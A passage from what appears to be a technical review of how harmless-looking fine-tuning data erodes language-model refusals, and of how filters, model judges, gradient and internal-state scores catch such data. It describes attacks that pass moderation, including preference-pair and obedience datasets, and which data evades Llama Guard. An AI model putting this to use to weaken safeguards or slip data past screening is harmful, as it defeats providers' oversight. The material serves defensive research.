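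They also suggest that text models are different because fine-tuning one overwrites both detection and refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues, however, found that the refusal signal survived in a text model. Their results are more informative about text models because they come from measurements inside one.

Two other studies make it more plausible that a model can recognize harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of harmful responses. The later the marker appeared, the more clearly the model's internal state there showed that the response was harmful. A model can therefore keep writing a harmful answer even when its internal state strongly signals harm.

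*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights involved in producing harmful responses and then fine-tuned the models on Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.036 for harmfulness, compared with 0.300 when fine-tuned with those weights intact. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, the scores were 0.153 and 0.224. This suggests that harmless data mostly unlocks an ability the model already has, which makes sense because Dolly contains nothing that would teach that ability.

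### Which explanations are compatible?

The first two explanations can both be true because one describes which part of the response changes and the other describes how the weights change. Training on an answer that opens abruptly could make openings like "I cannot" less likely, and so push the weights partly in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely. The usefulness of gradients from the first ten tokens fits this well.

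The third explanation is compatible with the first if the effect depends on how much the opening in the data differs from the one the model would have chosen. For a request that the model would have refused, training replaces "I cannot" with the start of an answer, whereas for an ordinary request it may only replace "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" with something more direct. Both changes could weaken refusals, but the first trains the model directly against refusing. This would explain why identical answers did more damage when they followed requests that the model tended to refuse.

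However, the opening words of the answers cannot fully explain the effect, because the requests matter too. Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on spoken questions and, separately, on transcripts of the same questions with the same answers. Training on the spoken questions raised the share of harmful answers from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on the transcripts lowered it to 2.1%.

The claim that uniform data is especially dangerous is harder to reconcile with the claim that a surface rule protects the model, because uniform data ought to offer plenty of surface rules. The effect may depend on whether the pattern is in the requests or the answers, though no one has tested this directly. If the alarming words in the requests follow a pattern, the model can limit what it learns to requests with that pattern. If the answers all look alike but the requests vary, as when He and colleagues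 turned random answers into lists, the model may learn to open every response the same way, even when the request is harmful.

The routing account is compatible with all three explanations because it concerns what survives the damage, not which data causes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues present it as an alternative to the similar-gradients explanation, but their results show that the choice of examples matters. *RefusalGuard* offers some evidence that refusal depends on a vulnerable internal structure. Protecting that structure while training on school mathematics kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA training did, and their maths scores were competitive.

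Only the stronger claims clearly conflict. If harmless examples did damage only when their first gradients resembled harmful ones, the gradual drift that Springer and colleagues describe could not happen. If a model lost refusals only by learning to answer requests it used to refuse, 100 random Alpaca examples should do almost no damage, but under full training they did more. Researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by varying the answers' openings and the initial refusal rate independently in the same model, with several seeds for each combination.

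## How much of this data do content filters catch?

Content filters flag very little benign-looking data, even when it seriously weakens a model's refusals. In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues ran Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, over the datasets from their fine-tuning experiments. It flagged every example in an openly harmful dataset but none of the 100 Alpaca examples picked by He and colleagues' method. In 2024, fine-tuning on examples picked by that method had raised Llama-2's attack success rate to about 70%.

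### What a filter computes

A content filter is usually a model that its developers have trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It reads one training example, estimates the probability that the text is harmful, and flags the example if the estimate is above a threshold:

flag z if P(harmful | z; φ) > τ

Here z is the example, φ is the filter's weights and τ is the threshold. Llama Guard labels the example "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the category.

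The effect of fine-tuning depends on θ, the weights of the model being trained, but the formula does not include θ. A filter therefore gives an example the same label whichever model the customer trains, even though He and colleagues' Alpaca examples weakened Llama-2-7B's refusals far more than Gemma's.

A filter also gives the data the same label however the provider trains the model, although the training method affects how much the data weakens refusals. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on obedience conversations like those from the 2023 experiments. The attack success rate rose from 11.3% for the original model to 23.7% when they trained all the weights and 64.0% when they trained only a LoRA add-on.

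In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) similarly object that moderation classifiers work from a fixed list of harms and have no information about the training process.

Damaging examples often share features, such as length and format, that a filter for violence or fraud does not check. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) ranked Alpaca examples by how likely they were to weaken a model's refusals. Of the 1,000 riskiest for Llama-3.1-8B, 872 had answers written point by point, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. The risky answers were also about two and a half times as long as average. Training on those 1,000 examples raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39.0%, while training on the 1,000 safest lowered it to 0%.

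Li and colleagues say that standard toxicity filters were not designed to find such examples, but they did not run any filter on them. Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that the filters fail. The October audit measured how many such examples one filter catches.

### The Llama Guard audit

Wang, Hu and colleagues counted an example as harmful if Llama Guard flagged either the request or the answer. The table lists the results and Llama-3.1-8B's average harm score on AdvBench after training on each dataset. The model scored 1.01 before training.

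| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 100.0% | 4.64 |
| Obedience conversations | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | 0.6% | 1.13 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 0.0% | 1.59 |
| The team's own harmless-looking dataset | 0.0% | 2.82 |

Llama Guard clearly separated the openly harmful data from the other four datasets. Among those four, the datasets it flagged more did less damage in one of the study's three models. That exact order did not hold in the other two models, and some of the gaps are small. Llama Guard flagged none of the team's own dataset, which did the most damage of the four in all three models.

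That last result is less striking because the team had already screened the dataset with another filter, WildGuard, and removed about 8.7% of the examples. One would expect a second filter trained for much the same job to find little in what remained. The 8.7% figure also suggests that filters can catch some of this kind of data. Without the screening, a provider might have noticed something odd about the file.

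The result for the 100 selected Alpaca examples is better evidence because no one wrote or rewrote them to get past a filter. But they had only a small effect on the newer models in this study, so the argument that Llama Guard misses seriously damaging data depends on the effect such examples had on older models.

Given the 0.6% for cleaned Alpaca, a few overlooked harmful examples may well help explain why ordinary datasets weaken refusals. In a file of 1,000 examples, 0.6% is six, and in 2023 fine-tuning on only ten openly harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. But overlooked examples can't explain the damage from the selected examples, none of which Llama Guard flagged, or why Llama-2 became much less safe when He and colleagues merely turned random answers into lists.

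Removing the flagged examples would also leave most of the risky ones in place. If the 0.6% rate holds for all of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples, Llama Guard would flag about 310 of them. Even if all of these were among the 1,000 that Li and colleagues ranked as riskiest, the filter would miss more than two-thirds of that group.

### Judges that look for bad intent

Several teams have deliberately built datasets that pass content moderation and still weaken refusals. One of these datasets contains only harmless preference pairs (two answers to the same request, with one marked as better). In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight published attacks that basic moderation of the data does not detect, and got all eight through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

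After training on the preference pairs from Yoon and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 70.2% of a set of harmful requests, up from about 7%. To test whether the data could have been spotted beforehand, the researchers ran the pairs and four other harmless-looking datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing. They also asked five recent general-purpose models to look for hidden malicious intent in the same datasets.

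These judges did much better on three of the datasets. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged every example in all three. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged nearly everything in two and a little over 60% in the third. One of the three consisted of obedience conversations, a kind of data that Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge missed completely in 2023. The newer judges are stronger models, but their task was also different. The 2023 judge rated how harmful the text was, and obedience conversations contain nothing harmful.

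None of the judges flagged anything in the fourth dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8% of the preference pairs, and the other four judges flagged none. Yoon and colleagues argue that the pairs look so much like ordinary customer data that a provider could not reject them without also rejecting honest customers.

OpenAI consistently refused jobs that used one of the five datasets to train GPT-4.1 models, saying that they violated its usage policies, although it had allowed the same kind of job for GPT-4o. Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI already recognised the pattern in the data, but the block could also have come from a test of the finished model.

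The test included no ordinary customer data, so it doesn't show providers how often the same judges would wrongly flag an innocent customer's data.

Model judges can also pick out individual examples to remove from a large dataset. Reddy and colleagues compared a model judge with their gradient-based filter on Tulu 3, and the judge did less to protect the resulting models from attack.

### Openly harmful data

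Filters are much more useful against openly harmful examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, tested how well various tools could find unsafe examples when fewer than 100 were hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations.

Each tool ranked the examples from most to least suspicious. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of the examples so far that are unsafe, and recall is the share of all the unsafe examples found so far. The benchmark's score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less.

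The researchers also ran a harder version, in which the harmless data included refusals of harmful requests. These refusals look a lot like unsafe examples, but a provider would want to keep them.

| Filter | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Aegis | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.27 | 0.25 |

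How much of this data is caught depends heavily on the filter. OpenAI's public tool caught the least, which is consistent with its poor performance on Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples in 2023.

The refusals hardly affected the filters, but methods that compare each example with known unsafe ones did much worse. The best of these methods, which used the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.99 in the easier version, higher than every filter. In the harder version its score fell to 0.59, well below WildGuard and Llama Guard, because such methods wrongly flagged many of the refusals as unsafe. A good filter may therefore be more dependable for openly harmful data.

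Catching this data is worthwhile even when there is little of it. *DATE-LM* found that models trained on the mixture, less than 1% of which was unsafe, behaved less safely than models trained on the ordinary conversations alone. A provider that dropped its content filter because of the results for benign-looking data would let in the worst files.

The 100% in the Llama Guard audit probably reflects how blatant that dataset was as much as how good the filter is. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Other models can also miss subtler statements. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model that raised few false alarms, let through a plainly hateful statement that contained no slur, which said that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

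### The cost of a stricter filter

A provider could lower the threshold so that the filter flags more examples. This should catch more of the openly harmful ones, but it would do little about those that look benign, because the filter scores examples by their content. Most of the extra flags would fall on harmless text that mentions violence, drugs or crime, and the poison-control line described earlier would be among the first customers affected.

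Content filters can flag too much harmless material, as tests on social media posts show. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Four of the models flagged between 21% and 28% of the same posts, and between 33% and 55% when their instructions included a different kind of example. Nearly all the models flagged more than 90% of the posts in a separate set that had already been moderated, so testing them only on harmful posts would have missed the over-flagging. Over-flagging is not inevitable, since Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% of the random posts. These rates may not carry over to fine-tuning files, which differ from social media posts.

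False alarms matter more when a provider accepts or rejects whole files. Suppose it rejects any file with at least one flagged example, and the filter flags 0.6% of examples, as Llama Guard did with cleaned Alpaca. If flags are independent, a file of n examples passes with probability 0.994ⁿ. The provider would reject about 45% of files with 100 examples and more than 99% of files with 1,000.

A provider can avoid this by tolerating a few flagged examples, as OpenAI's message about "too many examples" implies it does. But if it allows 1%, a customer can include ten openly harmful examples in a file of 1,000. The provider could instead delete the flagged examples and train on the rest, but that would inconvenience customers who need those examples, as Ayala's organisation did.

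Customers' complaints on the Microsoft and OpenAI forums suggest that filters can interfere with legitimate work, but they don't show how often this happens. To set a sensible threshold, a provider would need to know how many honest customers the filter turns away as well as how many harmful files it stops.

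## Can data be screened by its effect on the model?

An example's effect on the model can be predicted from gradients, from the model's internal state or with a separately trained ranker. In tests on open models, removing the fifth of a dataset predicted to be riskiest made the fine-tuned models noticeably safer, but usually not as safe as they had been before fine-tuning.

### The gradient score

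As explained earlier, one training step on an example z lowers the loss on another text, z′, by about the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. This follows from treating the loss as linear for a small change in the weights:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θ), θ′ − θ⟩

One training step on z changes the weights by θ′ − θ = −η∇ℓ(z; θ), and substituting this gives the result. Both gradients use the original weights, so a provider can compute their inner product without training the model.

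A one-sided ranking uses only the similarity between an example's gradient and those of harmful answers. He and colleagues also subtract the similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

Here g(z) is the candidate example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient of the refusals. Averaging means each candidate needs only two comparisons, however large the reference set is. The researchers rescaled the gradients because the ranking otherwise favoured short answers.

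The score uses a subtraction because a model's response to a harmful request depends on the ratio of the harmful answer's probability to the refusal's. A loss is a negative log probability, so one training step on z changes the logarithm of that ratio by about η times the score, ignoring the rescaling.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights. The harmful answers have the gradient (1, 0) and the refusals have the gradient (0, 1). Candidate A has the gradient (0.6, −0.8), and candidate B has (0.8, 0.6).

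| Candidate | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A one-sided ranking puts B first. But training on B makes both harmful answers and refusals more probable, and the increase in refusals offsets most of the harm. Training on A makes harmful answers more probable and refusals less probable, so the two-sided ranking correctly puts A first.

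Something similar may explain why fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1% with He and colleagues' one-sided ranking but only 3.8% with their two-sided one. The examples at the bottom of the one-sided ranking may have been unlike harmful answers but even less like refusals.

Real similarities are much smaller than those in the example. The researchers measured an average similarity to harmful answers of 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K maths problems, compared with about −0.04 for random examples.

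### Screening a million examples

A full gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, so storing a gradient for every example in a large dataset is impractical. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues introduced SimpleLoRIF, which compresses gradients enough to compare hundreds of thousands of examples.

In each layer, the gradient is a large matrix built from the layer's inputs and from the slope of the loss with respect to its outputs. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices, which shrinks the gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers while roughly preserving inner products. It then approximates the grid by two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity between two examples is

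s(z, z′) = Σ (u(z) · u(z′)) (v(z) · v(z′))

where the sum runs over the layers.

The method also saves time by computing gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks (the stacked groups of layers that process the text). The team chose four after testing how well gradients predicted which maths questions a model would learn to answer. Two blocks worked noticeably worse, and six or eight were little better than four. Because this was not a safety test, four may not be the best number for finding risky data.

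Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to screen the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3. They compared each one with 43,469 unsafe answers from the public SafeRLHF dataset, which they had grouped into clusters. Computing the compressed gradients of the Tulu 3 examples took about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers and called the rest SafeTulu.

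To test the result, they trained four models on SafeTulu, on all of Tulu 3, and on versions of Tulu 3 with 20% of the data removed. They chose the data to remove at random, with a model judge that rated the safety of the text, or with He and colleagues' two-sided score. The table gives attack success rates under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Model judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
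|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. It also gave the lowest rates under ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over several turns. The improvements over the full dataset were smaller against this attack, at 3 to 7 percentage points.

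Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%" under GCG. This is the relative drop for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The three main models have only 1 to 2 billion weights. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the rate fell by 4.7 points, but removing examples at random lowered it by 2 points.

These tests measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so the rates are not comparable with those for plain harmful requests. The comparison also has no results for the models before training, so it shows that SafeTulu is safer to train on than Tulu 3, but not how much safety the models lost.

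Gradient screening's advantage over the model judge is smaller than it looks. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of three different maths sources, which suggests that it had run out of unsafe examples and was mostly picking at random among those it rated completely safe. When the team varied the share of data removed for Llama-3.2-1B, the judge did best at 10%, with an attack success rate of 35.0%, and gradient screening did best at 20%, with 30.3%. With each method at its best setting, gradient screening led by 4.7 points rather than 8.7.

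Removing more data did not always help. When gradient screening removed 40% of Tulu 3, the rate rose to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no screening. A provider would need to choose the cutoff carefully, and the best cutoff for Tulu 3 might not suit a customer's file.

The smaller dataset had little effect on the models' abilities. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.1% for Qwen and from 35.2% to 36.7% for Olmo, while it fell from 33.4% to 32.6% for the small Llama model and from 68.5% to 67.5% for the large one. Qwen also followed instructions better, but it improved almost as much when the team removed examples at random. With SafeTulu, the rate at which models refused harmless requests fell slightly in three models and rose from 49.5% to 51.1% in Olmo.

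SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers, yet it did better here than a two-sided score. This seems to contradict the results on Alpaca and Dolly, but the methods differ in other ways. SimpleLoRIF uses the whole example, whereas He and colleagues designed their score around the first ten tokens of the answer. It also compares examples with many clusters of unsafe answers, while a single average can obscure the differences between kinds of harm. A two-sided version of SimpleLoRIF might do better still, and it should be less likely to remove refusals from the data.

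### Can gradients trace harm to unrelated data?

Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write code with security flaws may start giving malicious advice on other subjects.

They took two models that had become misaligned in this way and collected harmful answers each had given to questions unrelated to code. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones by comparing their gradients with those of the harmful answers. The AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, where 0.5 is chance.

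For Mistral at least, gradients clearly linked the insecure code to harmful answers that looked nothing like it. But the link was much weaker in the models before they were trained on insecure code, with an AUC of 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. The method therefore looks more useful for tracing a problem to its source than for predicting it. The misaligned models had also been trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and that alone might make the gradients differ.

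The team also could not reliably use one model's harmful answers with another model's gradients. Mistral's AUC was still 0.832 with Qwen's answers, but Qwen's fell to 0.247 with Mistral's, worse than guessing. SafeTulu did work across model families, even though the team computed all the gradients with a Qwen model of only 0.6 billion weights. The team suggests that ordinary loss of safety leaves a more general signal than emergent misalignment.

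### Scores from the model's internal state

Zhang and colleagues' DataShield method records the model's internal state as it processes an example, then uses that state to estimate whether the example would make the model more compliant. Recording the state needs only a forward pass through the model, whereas computing gradients requires a slow backward pass.

The researchers start with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They average the model's internal states for each kind of answer, then subtract the refusal average from the harmful-answer average to get a compliance direction, v. They take v from the layer that best separates the two kinds of answer, which is layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5.

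For each training example, the score is

score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the average internal state for the answer in the training data and h(y) is the average for the answer the model would have given itself. If the model would already have answered in much the same way, the score is close to zero. A high score means that the training answer lies further along the compliance direction than the model's own.

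Generating the model's own answer to every request would take too long, so the researchers replaced h(y) with the internal state at the end of the request. To check this shortcut, they compared average scores for several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were, and found correlations above 0.9. But the datasets contained plain refusals as well as helpful answers, so the correlation shows that the score distinguishes refusals from helpful answers, which is easier than ranking one harmless answer against another.

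The better evidence comes from training. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and from Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and trained models on the rest. They repeated this with four other methods. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench for DataShield and three of the others. It omits the Dolly results for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 because some published rows for those two models are identical and look like copying errors.

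| Model and data | Before training | No screening | He and colleagues | Li and colleagues | SEAL | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 47.5% | 34.0% | 18.0% | 21.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 9.5% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 3.5% | 21.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 6.5% | 51.5% | 54.5% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 12.5% |

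DataShield did best in every row. On Alpaca it removed most of the damage, but on Dolly it left Llama-3.1-8B answering about four times as many harmful requests as before training. If a small group of examples caused all the damage, removing a fifth of the data should have helped more. The comparison also doesn't include removing a random fifth, or show whether the models still learned what the data was meant to teach.

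Li and colleagues' method, fourth from the left in the results, also uses internal states. They find a safety-sensitive layer by slightly strengthening and weakening each layer and counting how often the model then refuses harmless requests. They score each example by its similarity to harmful answers at that layer, minus its similarity to refusals. When they left out the refusals, the examples ranked as riskiest did less damage to Llama-3 and those ranked as safest did more. Two-sided ranking therefore helps with internal states as well as gradients.

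Li and colleagues also tested their method on specialised data like that which a customer might upload. They trained models on code, medical questions or maths, and compared their screening with selecting examples at random.

| Model | Code | Medical questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.0% → 22.0% | 29.3% → 28.8% | 18.8% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5% → 10.3% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 14.5% → 14.5% |

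These are attack success rates on DirectHarm4, with random selection first and screening second. Screening helped somewhat with code but made almost no difference with maths. Task accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Screening may help less with specialised files because their examples are so alike. If so, the large improvements on Alpaca would overstate what most customers could expect.

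A content filter's probabilities can also be more informative than its flags. Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly by the probability of being unsafe that Llama Guard 3 assigned to each one, whether or not it was flagged. Training Llama-3-8B on the top 1,000 gave an attack success rate of 84.5% on HarmBench, almost the same as the 86.5% for DataShield's top 1,000. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice (2026)* likewise reports that the probabilities behind WildGuard's labels contain a lot of information about which examples are unsafe.

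But Llama Guard's ranking did not help find safe examples. Training on the 1,000 it considered safest still gave 54.5%, compared with 0% for DataShield's safest 1,000. Llama Guard's ranking also worked much less well for Llama-3.1-8B, where its riskiest examples gave 38.0% and DataShield's gave 85.0%. One would expect this from a score that doesn't depend on the model being trained.

How much these rankings improve on chance is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 13.0% after training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 random Dolly examples, whereas Li and colleagues report 51.0% for the same model, test set and number of examples.

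### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a closely related method that uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that researchers find a persona vector by prompting the model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and comparing the internal states. The original work covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

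To screen an example, researchers measure how far its answer lies along the persona vector and subtract the same measurement for the model's own answer. This projection difference has the same form as the DataShield score, but uses a vector for a character trait instead of one for compliance.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed how the projection difference relates to gradients. If a is the internal state at some layer, the effect of training on an example z on a trait v in a test text is roughly

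vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐℓ(z)

where each J is a matrix describing how the weights affect the internal state for one of the texts. The product of the two matrices captures how a weight change made for one text carries over to the other. If we replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, only vᵀ∇ₐℓ(z) remains. Kowal and colleagues argue that this is roughly proportional to the projection difference.

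Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference shortcut and 57 seconds with a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer. A full gradient method took 1,161 seconds, not counting some compute-heavy preparation.

The shortcut ignores how learning carries over between different texts. The researchers tested it on four datasets in which half of the examples were misaligned, such as bad medical advice or maths solutions with mistakes. It worked well when the training data was close in subject to the test questions. For the maths mistakes, the projection difference was less reliable than gradient methods, and the simpler version sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. This matters for benign-looking data because it is usually about something quite different from the harmful requests.

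Kowal and colleagues also screened a real dataset of conversations, OASST1. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5%, ranked by the simpler version, gave a score of 0.8 and left the model as helpful as training on the whole dataset did. However, 2–3% of OASST1 is toxic, so a content filter might have achieved some of this reduction. The model had also had no safety training, so the test does not show whether persona vectors can protect existing refusals.

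### Learning which examples to keep

Instead of choosing a formula in advance, a provider can learn from trial training which examples conflict with safety. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give every example an adjustable weight and look for the weights that would leave the fine-tuned model as safe as possible:

minimise over ω: average of ℓ(θ*(ω); safe answers)

where θ*(ω) minimises: average of σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

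Here σᵢ(ω) is the weight of example zᵢ, and θ*(ω) is the model trained on the weighted examples. The problem has two levels because judging any set of weights requires knowing what model they would produce.

SEAL approximates the solution by training two copies of the model side by side. Both learn from the customer's examples, but the first also learns from a set of safe answers. If the loss on an example is 2.0 in the first copy and 1.5 in the second, training on the safe answers has made that example harder to fit. The example probably conflicts with the safe answers, so SEAL lowers its weight. After many such updates, the provider keeps the examples with the highest weights.

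Shen and colleagues had fine-tuning services in mind, since a company like OpenAI already has safe answers from its own safety training. Compared with random selection, SEAL raised the win rate (how often a model's answers won a comparison) by 8.5% for Llama-3-8B and 9.7% for Merlinite-7B. The method allows for unsafe examples in the customer's file, so these gains are not specifically evidence about harmless-looking ones. The results on Alpaca and Dolly are more relevant. SEAL reduced the damage substantially on those datasets, but less than the two methods based on internal states did.

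SEAL's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It learns one weight for each example in a particular file, so a provider would have to repeat the process for every new file. Shen and colleagues found that a smaller model can choose the data for a larger one, which would reduce the computation.

### Counting the requests a model would refuse

If safety declines because a model learns to answer requests it used to refuse, a much simpler check would be to count how many of the customer's requests the original model refuses. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured such refusals to explain why safety declines, but did not test them as a way to screen data.

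Their results suggest this check could catch some files. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.0% of the requests in an openly harmful dataset and 34.2% of those in the team's own harmless-looking dataset. It refused only 8.0% of the obedience conversations and 2.0% of the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected. Rejecting any dataset with a refusal rate above 20% would have blocked the two that did the most damage to this model and allowed the other two.

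But four datasets are far too few to establish a limit, and other results from the same study are discouraging. In the experiment that added alarming words to harmless requests, the refusal rate before training hardly predicted the attack success rate afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.10 across nine versions of the data (1 would be a perfect match). The 20% limit would have rejected all nine. A 50% limit would have accepted a version with a 43% refusal rate, which led to a 32% attack success rate, and rejected one with a 100% refusal rate, which led to only 17%.

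Counting refusals also misses requests that the model almost refuses. A provider could instead measure how probable a standard refusal is after each request. In the four matched datasets described earlier, the average loss on such a refusal (lower means more probable) fell from 1.19 to 0.26 per token as the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. This measure is more sensitive, but it can't show whether the model will learn a narrow exception or become less inclined to refuse in general.

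The check would also create problems for honest customers. The poison-control line might want to fine-tune a model because the model refuses too many questions from callers. A high refusal rate would therefore be a poor reason to reject the file, though it would be a good reason to test the finished model carefully.

### Access, cost and evidence

Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on 10,000 Alpaca examples, using Llama-3-8B and Nvidia L40 chips. The table's figures for SimpleLoRIF and persona vectors are rough because they are scaled from the other studies, which used different models or hardware.

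| Method | Access needed | Reference data | Time for 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' score | Gradients | Harmful answers and refusals | 3.5 hours |
| SimpleLoRIF | Gradients of a small model | Unsafe answers | About 5 minutes on one H100 |
| Li and colleagues' score | Internal states | Harmful answers and refusals | 10 minutes |
| DataShield | Internal states | Harmful answers and refusals | 30 minutes |
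| Persona vectors | Internal states | Prompts that show or suppress a trait | About 24 minutes |
| SEAL | Ability to train the model | Safe answers | 40 hours on two chips |
| Refusal check | The model's answers | None | Not measured |

A provider has all the access these methods require, and most of them seem fast enough to be practical. The GPT-4.1 mini job described earlier trained in about 47 minutes, so a half-hour check would add a noticeable but tolerable delay. A forty-hour check would be hard to justify for a routine job.

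Customers of a hosted model usually can't see its weights or internal states, so they can't run most of these checks on it. They could instead screen their data with a small open model, as Reddy and colleagues did. This would help them avoid weakening the hosted model's refusals by accident, provided that roughly the same examples were risky for both models.

DataShield has the best results on ordinary harmless datasets, while SimpleLoRIF has had the largest test, with the most thorough checks of the models' abilities. No study compares the two directly. Both teams retrained models on the screened data, which matters because a plausible score can still poorly predict what happens when the data changes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* cites several studies in which estimates of an example's influence on a language model corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting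 it. In the retest described earlier, three rankings put the most damaging set of examples first in only 6 of 18 cases.

A provider would also need to decide whether a file is dangerous at all. The screening experiments mostly rank the examples within a dataset and remove a fixed share, so they would remove 2,000 examples from a safe file of 10,000. To avoid this, a provider would need a cutoff that means the same thing for different files, and would have to measure the effects of many ordinary customer files to set it. The public datasets in these studies are a poor substitute, partly because nobody wrote them to get past the screening.

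## Where does data screening fail, and what does testing the finished model add?

Effect-based screening usually scores each training example separately. But an example can be risky for one model and harmless for another, or do damage only when combined with certain other examples. Testing the finished model avoids both problems because it measures the whole file's effect on that model, though it can find only the failures that the test prompts bring out.

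### Scores depend on the models and answers behind them

An example's score depends on how a particular model processes it and on which harmful answers the researchers chose for comparison. When He and colleagues took those answers from hate speech instead of illegal activities, the examples they ranked highest were much less damaging. A provider that leaves fraud out of its comparison answers may therefore miss examples that weaken a model's refusals to help with fraud.

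In *Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs Through Consensus Subspace Alignment*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to make risk scores less dependent on one model by averaging scores from Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. (Their method is also called DataShield, but it is not the DataShield described earlier.) They removed the riskiest Alpaca examples and trained four other models on the rest. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The best competing method was the same for all four models.

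| Model | Nothing removed | Random removal | Best rival method | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 76.0% | 70.2% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0% | 36.8% | 24.8% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 51.3% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.1% | 29.3% | 18.1% | 11.5% |

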